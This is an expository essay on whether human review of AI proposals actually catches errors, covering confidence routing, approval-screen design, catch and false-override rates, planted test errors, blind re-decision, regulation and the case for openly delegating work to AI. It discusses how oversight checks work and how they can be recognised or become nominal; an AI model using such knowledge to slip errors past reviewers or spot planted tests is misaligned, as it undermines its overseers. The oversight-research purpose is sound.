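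But 20 wrong proposals never reach her because the AI was confident about them, so this review can catch at most 60% of the errors. A system that applies last year's tenancy law, or never received an amendment to the lease, can be wrong with high confidence on every lease the change affects. Routing would also have failed for the heart-sound AI if its confidence had stayed high while its accuracy collapsed.

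Cohen and colleagues calculated how a routing rule would have changed the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's probabilities for each visual puzzle. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top choice had a much higher probability than the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Almost all the gain would have come from puzzles the AI got right, where the rule would have prevented people from overriding it. On puzzles the AI got wrong, the share that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The sizes of these effects are rough because the calculation was done after the experiment and used only 20 people's answers, but the trade-off is what one would expect.

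The AI's confidence is still worth showing to people. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy, while written explanations did not. But the confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right, so before using it to route cases, an organisation should check how often proposals marked "95% sure" are right on its own work.

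Two additions limit the damage from confident errors. The first is to judge the stakes from facts in the case, such as the annual rent and the length of the lease, and send every high-stakes case to a person however confident the AI is. The second is to send a random sample of the other confident proposals as well. In the example, a sample of 100 of the 800 unexamined proposals would include at least one of the 20 wrong ones about 93% of the time. Checking the sample stops few errors, but finding even one may reveal that the system is using last year's law.

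### How the AI puts its proposal

The wording of a proposal affects what a reviewer can do with it. The table compares four ways of presenting a recommendation.

| What the AI does | Where it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the reviewer's view first | Keeps a record of her own judgement | She gives way as soon as the AI disagrees |
| Argues both sides | Judgement calls | A plain error starts to look like a matter of opinion |
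| Marks the judgement calls | Choices hidden inside finished work | The AI doesn't recognise a choice, or lists so many that nobody reads them |
| States what it did not check | Errors that don't show in the file | The AI doesn't know about the gap |

The experiments above give mixed evidence for asking first, and the evidence for the other three is thinner. On arguing the other side, *Innovating with Generative AI* proposes that the AI present the strongest case for an idea before evaluators score it, because people who screen ideas tend to dwell on the risks. A claims desk could do the same by showing the doctor the best case for paying before she sees a proposed refusal. This suits a desk whose usual mistake is refusing claims it should pay. If the desk also tends to pay claims it should refuse, the AI should argue for each option, and the screen should vary which argument comes first.

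Marking a judgement call works best when the reviewer can try the alternative. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which researchers broke data analyses into steps and assumptions that users could edit, and this made users better at checking and steering the work. In the farming example, an agent could report the gain on both measures of productivity and point out that the board's threshold lies between the two results. The analyst would then know that her recommendation depends on which measure she uses.

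A list of what the AI did not check matters because an answer on the screen discourages people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people requested the advice or simply saw it. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

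The fall in accuracy partly reflects the choice of questions, since ordinary advice is often right. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a review, where the honest response to a missing document is to send the case back. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors brought back some of these answers, but people still gave far fewer than they did without AI. An approval screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" gives reviewers no way to say they don't know.

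#### What developers ask of their models

The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI also tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda.

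Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains similar guidance, with more on users' own reasoning. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Claude should also do only what it has been authorised to do, be honest about what it did and didn't do, and raise concerns while leaving the final decision to the person in charge.

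These rules address manipulation and unauthorised action better than they address users' ordinary deference to the model. An agent that honestly recommends one of two reasonable methods has no agenda and stays within its scope, yet the trial of 50 analysts suggests that most users will follow its recommendation. Asking a model for "balanced perspectives" comes closer to addressing deference, but the phrase "where relevant" relies on the model to recognise that there is a choice. An organisation can write a stricter instruction, such as requiring the model to name the main alternative and show its result, and then check a sample of proposals for compliance.

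### A redesigned approval screen

Suppose the lawyer's current screen shows the word "Sign", a paragraph of reasons and a large button marked "Approve". A better screen would take her through the lease in stages. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that is a working example of part of this design. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, and the tool then shows the two side by side with excerpts from the source document.

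| Stage | What the lawyer sees or does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | The lease, the client's instructions and the reason this case reached her, such as "rent above $200,000 a year" | She starts from the evidence |
| 2. Answer | "Sign", "renegotiate" or "can't tell yet", and the clause that matters most to her | Records her view before the AI can influence it |
| 3. Compare | Only the points where she and the AI differ, each with a link that opens the lease at the clause | Makes a disagreement quick to check |
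| 4. Choose | "Is the early termination clause worth reopening talks?", with the best case for each answer and the fact that might settle it | Separates the judgement call from possible errors |
| 5. Gaps | "Clause 14 refers to a side letter that is not in the file" | Gives her a reason to wait |
| 6. Decide | "Sign", "renegotiate" and "send back", with the same number of clicks for each | Makes objecting as easy as approving |

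The system stores its recommendation before the reviewer opens the case, so her answer can't influence it. The note explaining why the case was sent to her should describe the case and not the AI's opinion of it, since "the AI is unsure whether to sign" would reveal part of the recommendation. If she changes her answer at the end or overrules the AI, she writes one line on what in the lease led her to do so. Requiring the line in both cases keeps agreement from becoming the quicker option.

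Suppose she answers "renegotiate" because the landlord can end the lease with three months' notice, and the AI recommends "sign". At the third stage, she discovers that the AI read the notice period as thirteen months, an error she can settle by checking the clause. If both had read three months, the disagreement would move to the fourth stage, where the deciding fact might be how much the client would have to spend on fitting out the office. The AI can't work that out from the lease, but she can ask the client.

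The firm keeps her first answer, the AI's recommendation and the final decision for every case. If she and her colleagues used to disagree with the AI on one lease in ten and now disagree on one in four, someone should find out whether the leases, the lawyers or the software has changed. A colleague who hasn't seen either answer should review the cases where she changed her answer to match the AI's without opening the disputed clause.

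This screen will be slower to use and less popular than a single button. If the routing rule sends the lawyer more leases than she has time for, she will probably start typing "sign" at the second stage just to see what the AI recommends.

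## Testing whether the review catches errors

A firm that installs a better approval screen still has to find out whether its lawyers now stop more bad recommendations. The override rate is the easiest figure to check because the software can record it automatically. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The reasons are worth reading, but the rate alone is little evidence of whether the lawyers are catching more errors.

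Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 30 and approves the rest, so she agrees with the system 97% of the time. A second reviewer picks 30 proposals at random and rejects them unread. He also agrees 97% of the time, but he stops only about one wrong proposal on average and has a 40% chance of stopping none.

A higher override rate doesn't show that the review is working better, since reviewers may be rejecting good proposals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement doesn't prove reliance, because the person may already have reached the same answer alone.

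The firm needs both the catch rate and the *false override rate*, the share of correct proposals that a reviewer overrides, to tell the two reviewers apart. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of 0%, while the random one has about 3% for both.

### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, is used to measure separately how well people can distinguish two things and how readily they report a difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI.

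A reviewer feels some doubt about each proposal and objects when that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong proposals usually cause more doubt than correct ones, but some errors look ordinary and some correct proposals look odd. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the difference between her average doubt about wrong proposals and her average doubt about correct ones, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, she can't tell wrong proposals from correct ones. Her threshold is separate from her sensitivity, so two reviewers with the same sensitivity may need different amounts of doubt before they object.

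Both can be worked out from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 75% of wrong proposals and overrides 5% of correct ones has *z* values of 0.67 and −1.64, so her *d′* is about 2.3. The table shows how her results on the same 1,000 proposals change if her threshold moves and her skill stays the same.

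| Readiness to object | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors caught, of 30 | Correct proposals overridden, of 970 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1% | 15 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Medium | 75% | 5% | 22 or 23 | 48 or 49 | 7% |
| High | 93% | 20% | 28 | 194 | 22% |

The override rate rises ninefold, although she is no better at spotting errors. Even at the medium setting, about two-thirds of her overrides are mistakes because correct proposals far outnumber incorrect ones.

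The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false override. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, give the standard formula for the threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). If 3% of proposals are wrong, the low setting is best when a missed error is about twice as harmful as a false override, the medium setting when it is about ten times as harmful, and the high setting when it is nearly 70 times as harmful.

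Skill and threshold also need different remedies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish the situations they face. Telling the lawyers to be more suspicious moves them down the table, so they catch more errors but also reject more good advice. To raise *d′*, the firm has to give them better evidence or more training.

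A catch rate on its own can mislead as badly as an override rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Participants rejected 80% of the wrong AI advice that contradicted their first answer, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted it. They were mostly keeping their first answer, and the two averages give a *d′* of only about 0.4.

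### Comparing review time with reading time

The easiest test uses the approval log. Suppose nobody can read one of the firm's leases in less than 20 minutes, and a lawyer approved 240 of 300 recommendations in under five minutes each. She can't have read those 240 leases. If errors that show only in the lease are spread evenly across the 300 recommendations, she could have caught at most 20% of them.

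An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that how many errors a reviewer catches can depend closely on how much it checks. An AI model checked short financial briefs against company accounts. The briefs covered three figures for each of three companies, and some contained one planted error. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line, and all of them when it could look up nine. People would probably catch fewer with nine lookups, since they can look straight at a wrong number and miss it.

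Long review times still prove little. Once staff know that someone is checking the log, they can simply leave the screen open.

### Having a second professional decide again

In a blind re-decision, a second lawyer decides the case from the lease and the client's instructions, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first lawyer's decision. If her answer differs from the approved one, someone checks the disputed clause to find out whether there was an error or just a difference of opinion.

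The firm should draw the sample at random from every kind of proposal. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software, describes a manager who reviewed candidates marked "green" but only glanced at those marked "red" before rejecting them. An audit of only the shortlisted candidates would have found careful review and missed the cursory rejections. The sample should also include overrides, or the firm won't learn how many of them were mistakes.

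If the second lawyer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen approvals, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are wrong. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for *n* clean cases, which is close to 3/*n*. However, the reviewer may not be the reason the error rate is low. If only one proposal in 1,000 was wrong to begin with, someone who approved everything without reading it would pass the same audit about three times in four.

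The second lawyer may also make the same mistake as the AI. Berger and colleagues studied cases where the AI was wrong and one person, working without its advice, had disagreed with it. A second person, also working independently, rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person rejected its answer 29% of the time, so disagreement doesn't prove that the AI made an error. Many of the people in these datasets were not professionals, and an auditor with a full file and an hour to spare should do better. Even so, a clean audit probably understates the error rate.

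Some organisations could make blind decisions part of daily work. Berger and colleagues tested a rule under which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across the ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the rule was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the advice. It did better overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that adopts such a rule for its accuracy may therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

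### Why rare errors have to be planted

Blind re-decision is also a slow way to measure a catch rate, because the second lawyer has to find the errors first. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, she must decide about 2,000 leases to find 60 errors, which at an hour each is more than a year's work. Measuring the catch rate gets harder as the AI improves, and at an error rate of 0.5% she would need to decide 12,000 leases to find the same number.

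*Planted errors* avoid this problem. Someone puts proposals known to be wrong among the real ones and records whether the reviewer stops them. If the firm's lawyers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. The table compares this result with smaller and larger tests, and with audits that find nothing.

| Result | What it supports at 95% confidence |
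|---|---|
| 15 of 20 planted errors caught | A catch rate between 53% and 89% |
| 45 of 60 caught | Between 63% and 84% |
| 150 of 200 caught | Between 69% and 80% |
| No errors in 5 audited approvals | An error rate below 45% |
| No errors in 60 | Below 5% |
| No errors in 300 | Below 1% |

These ranges assume that the cases are independent. If one lawyer catches every error and another catches none, the uncertainty about the team is larger than these ranges.

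The test should also include correct proposals, some of them unusual. If it counted only the errors people caught, reviewers could score well by flagging everything. For this reason, Peh and colleagues include true but surprising statements alongside the errors in their test. Here, one such proposal could be a sound recommendation to sign a lease with a strange but harmless clause.

### Planted threats at airports

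Airports have tested people this way for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the screen shows at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the planted image, so the test doesn't hide a real weapon.

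Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system put them in about 3% of bags. To check whether officers' scores on planted threats predicted how well they detected real ones, the researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

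The scores therefore identify the better officers but overstate everyone's performance. Officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the planted ones. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, because officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. This meant they couldn't calculate anyone's sensitivity, and some high scorers may simply have pressed the button more readily.

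Scoring individual officers takes many planted threats. About 100 per officer were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the average officer missed more than 10%. Testing experts recommend a higher standard of reliability for scores that have consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took an average of 214 threats per officer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger, also advised combining a lot of data and using a large, representative set of threats.

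Few professional offices could reach those numbers. Suppose a lawyer reviews 1,000 leases a year and 3% of them contain a planted error. She would see 30 planted errors a year, so scoring her fairly would take about seven years. A team of ten would see 300 in one year, so the firm could measure how well its review catches errors long before it could rank its lawyers.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and airports use planted threats partly to keep screening officers alert. A firm that plants many errors in one week will probably measure a higher catch rate than it has in an ordinary week. Planting a few errors throughout the year takes longer but gives a more accurate estimate, and it may also improve the review.

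### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors can also test how well reviewers check documents. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scientific peer review, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes a similar experiment in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. These figures probably understate how many bad papers the reviewers would have stopped, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no need to look for a third. Planting only one error in each test proposal gives a clearer result.

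The planted errors should match the ones the AI makes, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A lease test with only wrong dates and rents would not show whether reviewers notice when a recommendation leaves out the early termination clause.

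It may not be possible to have the AI write the errors itself. When Peh and colleagues told a commercial model to state something false about a document, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use code to insert errors after the model finishes its draft.

One objection to testing with planted cases is that reviewers may learn to recognise them. Airport officers have said that they sometimes spot a planted threat because it looks artificial, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 officers 600 images with planted threats, about one in six of which had such a flaw. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but passing through other objects made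 no clear difference. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

That is a small effect, but planted leases may be easier to recognise than planted bombs. Lawyers talk to each other, and a file with no emails in it or a client nobody has heard of would stand out. The safest source is a real recommendation that someone later found to be wrong, attached to its original lease with the names changed. The firm should also retire each case after a few uses. At the airport, scores on planted threats rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had improved or had learned to recognise the images. To check whether lawyers are recognising planted cases, a firm can ask them afterwards which cases they thought were planted and see whether they guessed better than chance.

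### Real clients and patients

A planted recommendation must never take effect. The software should intercept it as soon as the reviewer decides. The dangerous command shown to 1,053 coding testers, for example, could not run. The software should also immediately tell anyone who catches the error that it was a test, or a doctor might phone a patient about a refusal that doesn't exist. Hospitals should keep planted cases out of urgent queues, where even a few minutes' delay could hurt someone. If a blind audit finds a real mistake, the organisation has to reopen that case, even if this spoils the test.

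Reviewers should know that planted cases will appear, though not when. The airport's officers knew that the system monitored them, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. Outside aviation, ICO guidance mentions "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, but a firm with few planted cases shouldn't, because a lawyer who catches 75% of errors in the long run will still miss at least three out of five planted errors about one time in ten.

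### Changing the proposal at random

Planting errors doesn't work for pure judgement calls, where no option is clearly wrong, but the firm can still test whether its lawyers make these decisions themselves. It takes closed leases where both signing and renegotiating were defensible and has the AI recommend one or the other at random. Suppose lawyers choose to sign in 40 of the 50 reviews where the AI recommends signing, and in 15 of the 50 where it recommends renegotiating. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 67, so the recommendation determined the lawyer's choice in roughly half of the reviews. The 72-point figure from the trial of 50 analysts came from the same method.

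This is the strongest of the tests because it directly measures whether the outcome depends on the proposal. It can also measure whether reviewers catch errors. If some lawyers see a recommendation based on the correct notice period and others see the same recommendation based on a wrong one, the firm gets a catch rate and a false override rate from the same leases. A low catch rate then can't be due to the planted cases being harder than the rest.

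This test also takes the most work, since someone has to prepare two convincing versions of each case and find enough reviewers who haven't seen it. A large effect doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong to follow the AI. An effect near zero may mean that they think for themselves, or that they ignore the recommendations and the firm gains nothing by paying for them. On live cases, the firm would need two defensible options and the client's consent, because a client who pays for a lawyer's judgement hasn't agreed to have it influenced by a random choice. Closed cases are therefore usually the better choice.

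The organisation can write down a standard for some apparent judgement calls before the test. Langer, Baum and Schlicker make this point about unfairness, which a reviewer can detect only after someone has chosen a definition of fairness. If the firm decides that no client should fit out an office on a lease the landlord can end within six months, a recommendation that breaks this rule is an error, and the firm can plant one to see whether reviewers catch it.

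### Testing for regulators

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a large group of high-risk uses. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

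Checking a review against a checklist is cheap, but a review that catches no errors may still pass. Measuring how well the review catches errors provides real evidence, but Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that it takes expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat it. They also worry that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. As one solution, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding measurement if the results are unclear.

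That order has a weakness, because a nominal review can pass every item on the checklist. A reviewer may be qualified, trained and free to reject any proposal, but never reject one. A modest test with planted errors would show that she misses them, and it takes far less work than the research needed to compare several designs. It makes more sense to run such a test routinely, and again whenever the AI changes, since lawyers who have learned to spot the old model's misread dates may not notice what the new one leaves out.

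## Choosing between keeping the review and delegating openly

Once a firm knows its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, it can work out whether the review does more good than harm. If the review doesn't, the firm can improve it, limit it to the cases where it helps, or drop it. Dropping it is defensible only if the firm then delegates openly.

### The break-even catch rate

A reviewer removes an error when she catches a wrong proposal and adds one when she overrides a correct one. Let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* her catch rate and *f* her false override rate. Let *M* be the harm from a wrong proposal that takes effect, *F* the harm from a false override, and *r* the cost of reviewing one proposal, including any delay. The review is worth keeping if

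*c·w·M* > *f*·(1 − *w*)·*F* + *r*

The left side is the average harm that the review prevents per proposal. The right side is the harm it causes plus its cost.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 2% are wrong, and reviewers override 1% of the correct ones. For now, we ignore the cost of the review and treat all errors as equally harmful. Without a review, 20 wrong proposals take effect. Reviewers turn an average of 9.8 correct proposals into errors, so they have to catch 9.8 of the 20 wrong ones, or 49%, to break even.

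| Catch rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
| 14% | 2.8 | 9.8 | 27 | 7 more |
| 49% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 20 | The same |
| 70% | 14 | 9.8 | 15.8 | About 4 fewer |

The table assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong proposal then gets the answer right. If she sometimes replaces one mistake with another, the break-even rate is higher.

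The coding testers who saw a dangerous command had a catch rate close to 14%. But running a destructive command does much more damage than refusing a harmless one, and this difference can reverse the result. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the break-even rate falls to 4.9%, and even a review with a 14% catch rate does more good than harm.

Including costs can reverse the conclusion again. Suppose a missed error costs $1,000, a false override $100 and each review $5. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals then costs $5,000 in time and $980 in false overrides. The 20 errors would cost $20,000 if none were caught, so reviewers have to catch about 30% of them to recover the $5,980.

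A better AI makes the review harder to justify. If only 0.5% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers can catch at most 5 errors but will wrongly override about 10 correct proposals. If a missed error and a false override are equally harmful, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good. One remedy is to have a colleague confirm each override before it takes effect. This adds fairly little work, since reviewers who catch 70% of errors override only about 24 of the original 1,000 proposals.

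A firm can also split the proposals into groups and do the calculation for each. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 leases have unusual clauses and account for 15 of the 20 errors, while the other 800 account for 5. If a false override does as much harm as a missed error, and the false override rate is the same 1%, the break-even catch rate is 12% for the unusual leases. For the ordinary ones it is 159%, so reviewing them would add more errors than it removed. If reviewers check only the unusual leases and catch 70% of the errors in them, the firm ends up with nearly 9 fewer errors than with no review. Reviewing all 1,000 leases at the same catch rate would take five times as many reviews and leave the firm with only about 4 fewer errors.

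### People with AI compared with AI alone

Few organisations have measured both rates, so research on how well people and AI perform together is often the best evidence they have. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

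Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but a follow-up by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a similar pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) below the better of people alone and AI alone.

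Fewer than one result in ten came with a test of the AI by itself. The other comparisons help an organisation decide whether to adopt an AI, but it needs to know how the AI performs alone to decide whether to keep the reviewer. The benchmark is also demanding, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing both scores, while an organisation has to choose beforehand. The results also varied widely, and over 90% of the variation came from differences between studies that chance doesn't explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

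In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. Confident predictions helped, but uncertain ones did harm. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. The paper concludes that it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

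More recent experiments had similar results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored lower with the AI's help than the AI did alone. People who classified heart sounds with an AI's help also scored lower than the AI alone while it was still working well.

This is fairly good evidence that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will lower its average accuracy if she can overrule it on anything. It is weaker evidence for removing her. Experiments like these usually give the AI all the relevant information in writing, whereas a practising doctor may know something that isn't in the file. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who makes ten trivial mistakes and prevents one death lowers the average, even though few hospitals would want to lose her.

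### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best-known test of letting an AI decide how much review a case gets. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening or to screening in which an AI first scored the scan for cancer risk (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*).

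The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among 105,934 women. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93. Chance could easily explain a difference of 11, which headlines called a 12% reduction. The result met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group did no worse, within a margin.

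Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new system reduced screen reading by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%. Using one reader instead of two for every woman would have reduced reading by 50%, so the great majority of scans must have had a single reader. The extra detections did not come with more false alarms, since epocrates gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, which would explain why interval cancers fell by much less than detections rose.

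MASAI is strong evidence because it randomised a large number of women and measured what happened to them afterwards. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, whoever read the scan, so the trial didn't have the problem a doctor has when she never learns what happened to the patients she didn't biopsy.

But in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared one by itself. The hospitals used the AI to determine whether a second radiologist would read the scan too. No group in the trial had the AI working alone or a single radiologist working without it, so the results don't show how many cancers the remaining radiologist caught that the AI would have missed. An insurer that cited MASAI to justify refusing claims without a doctor's review would be going well beyond the evidence. It would have a better case for replacing two reviewers with one when the AI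 rates the risk as low, if it first ran a similar trial.

### Arguments for and against open delegation

The main argument for open delegation is that a nominal review misleads everyone who relies on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that requiring clinicians to approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors. In their example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right.

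If a hospital openly delegated such results to an AI, it could no longer point to a reviewer's signature. It would have to state which cases the AI handles, keep records of what it did, and name someone responsible for the whole system. That person would have a reason to test the system, whereas a reviewer who signs 200 results a day lacks the time and data to do so.

Open delegation can also come to exist in name only. A log that nobody reads protects patients no better than a signature from a reviewer who didn't check the decision. An organisation that let its reviews become cursory because checking cost too much may well cut back on testing for the same reason. Open delegation is therefore an improvement only if the organisation spends part of the savings on sampling and tests.

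In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (spinellis.gr), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis compares delegating to an AI agent with delegating to employees and suppliers. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, controlled both his trading and the office that recorded it. The inquiry found that managers had failed to understand the work, separate the duties or act on warnings. It did not blame delegation itself. Spinellis would delegate bounded, observable and reversible tasks that have objective checks. He would have people keep final responsibility for safety-critical decisions and for employment and legal judgements.

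#### Reasons owed to the person affected

Someone who loses a benefit or has a claim refused can reasonably ask why, and expect an answer from a person who could have decided otherwise. An AI can write an explanation, but no person answers for it. This is a serious objection to delegating refusals, but it does little to defend a nominal review, because a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim has no reasons to give either.

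A partial answer is to delegate decisions in one direction only. An insurer could let the AI approve claims automatically but send every proposed refusal to a doctor. Patients then lose nothing from the AI's decisions, and the insurer pays for any claims the AI wrongly approves. Letting patients appeal to a person who decides afresh also helps, but it isn't enough on its own if as few patients appeal as Cigna expected.

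#### Rare catastrophic errors

Average results are little help in estimating how often catastrophic errors occur. If reviewers check 1,250 proposals and find no catastrophic error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24% at 95% confidence, or 240 catastrophic errors a year across 100,000 proposals. An AI can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices, whereas a careless employee usually does damage more slowly.

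Supporters of delegation can reply that people are bad at catching rare errors too. A better protection is to exclude the cases where a catastrophe is possible, for example by capping the rent on leases the AI may approve or keeping dangerous drugs off its list. These limits work only against dangers that somebody foresaw, but a reviewer who still reads the proposals may notice others.

#### Judgement calls

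The break-even formula doesn't apply to a judgement call, since there are no errors to count. An organisation has to make the judgement itself before it can openly delegate the work that depends on it. The farming cooperative's board, for example, could decide that productivity means yield per unit of cost, write that down and let an agent calculate it. If the board can't state a rule in advance, delegating the work lets the agent choose the cooperative's aims.

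Delegation does have one advantage here, which is that clients with the same lease get the same advice whichever lawyer is on duty. But if the AI's preference is a poor one, they all get the same poor choice.

#### Taking the work back

An organisation that delegates a task gradually loses the people who could do it. Spinellis points to Boeing, which had suppliers build large sections of its 787 aircraft. The programme ran nearly three years late, partly because Boeing had weakened its own ability to see and fix problems. An AI supplier can also change its model, prices or terms with little notice.

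This objection also applies to reviewed work. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that professionals may lose skill while they are still nominally in charge. An organisation that believes its review works is less likely to notice the loss. Open delegation at least makes the dependence on AI visible, so managers can plan for it.

### Utah's staged hand-over

Staged hand-overs are meant to settle these arguments case by case. Reviewers check every proposal in a first batch, and the organisation moves to lighter checking only if the results meet a threshold set in advance. Utah has been trying this with prescriptions since January 2026, under a programme that lets the state suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI.

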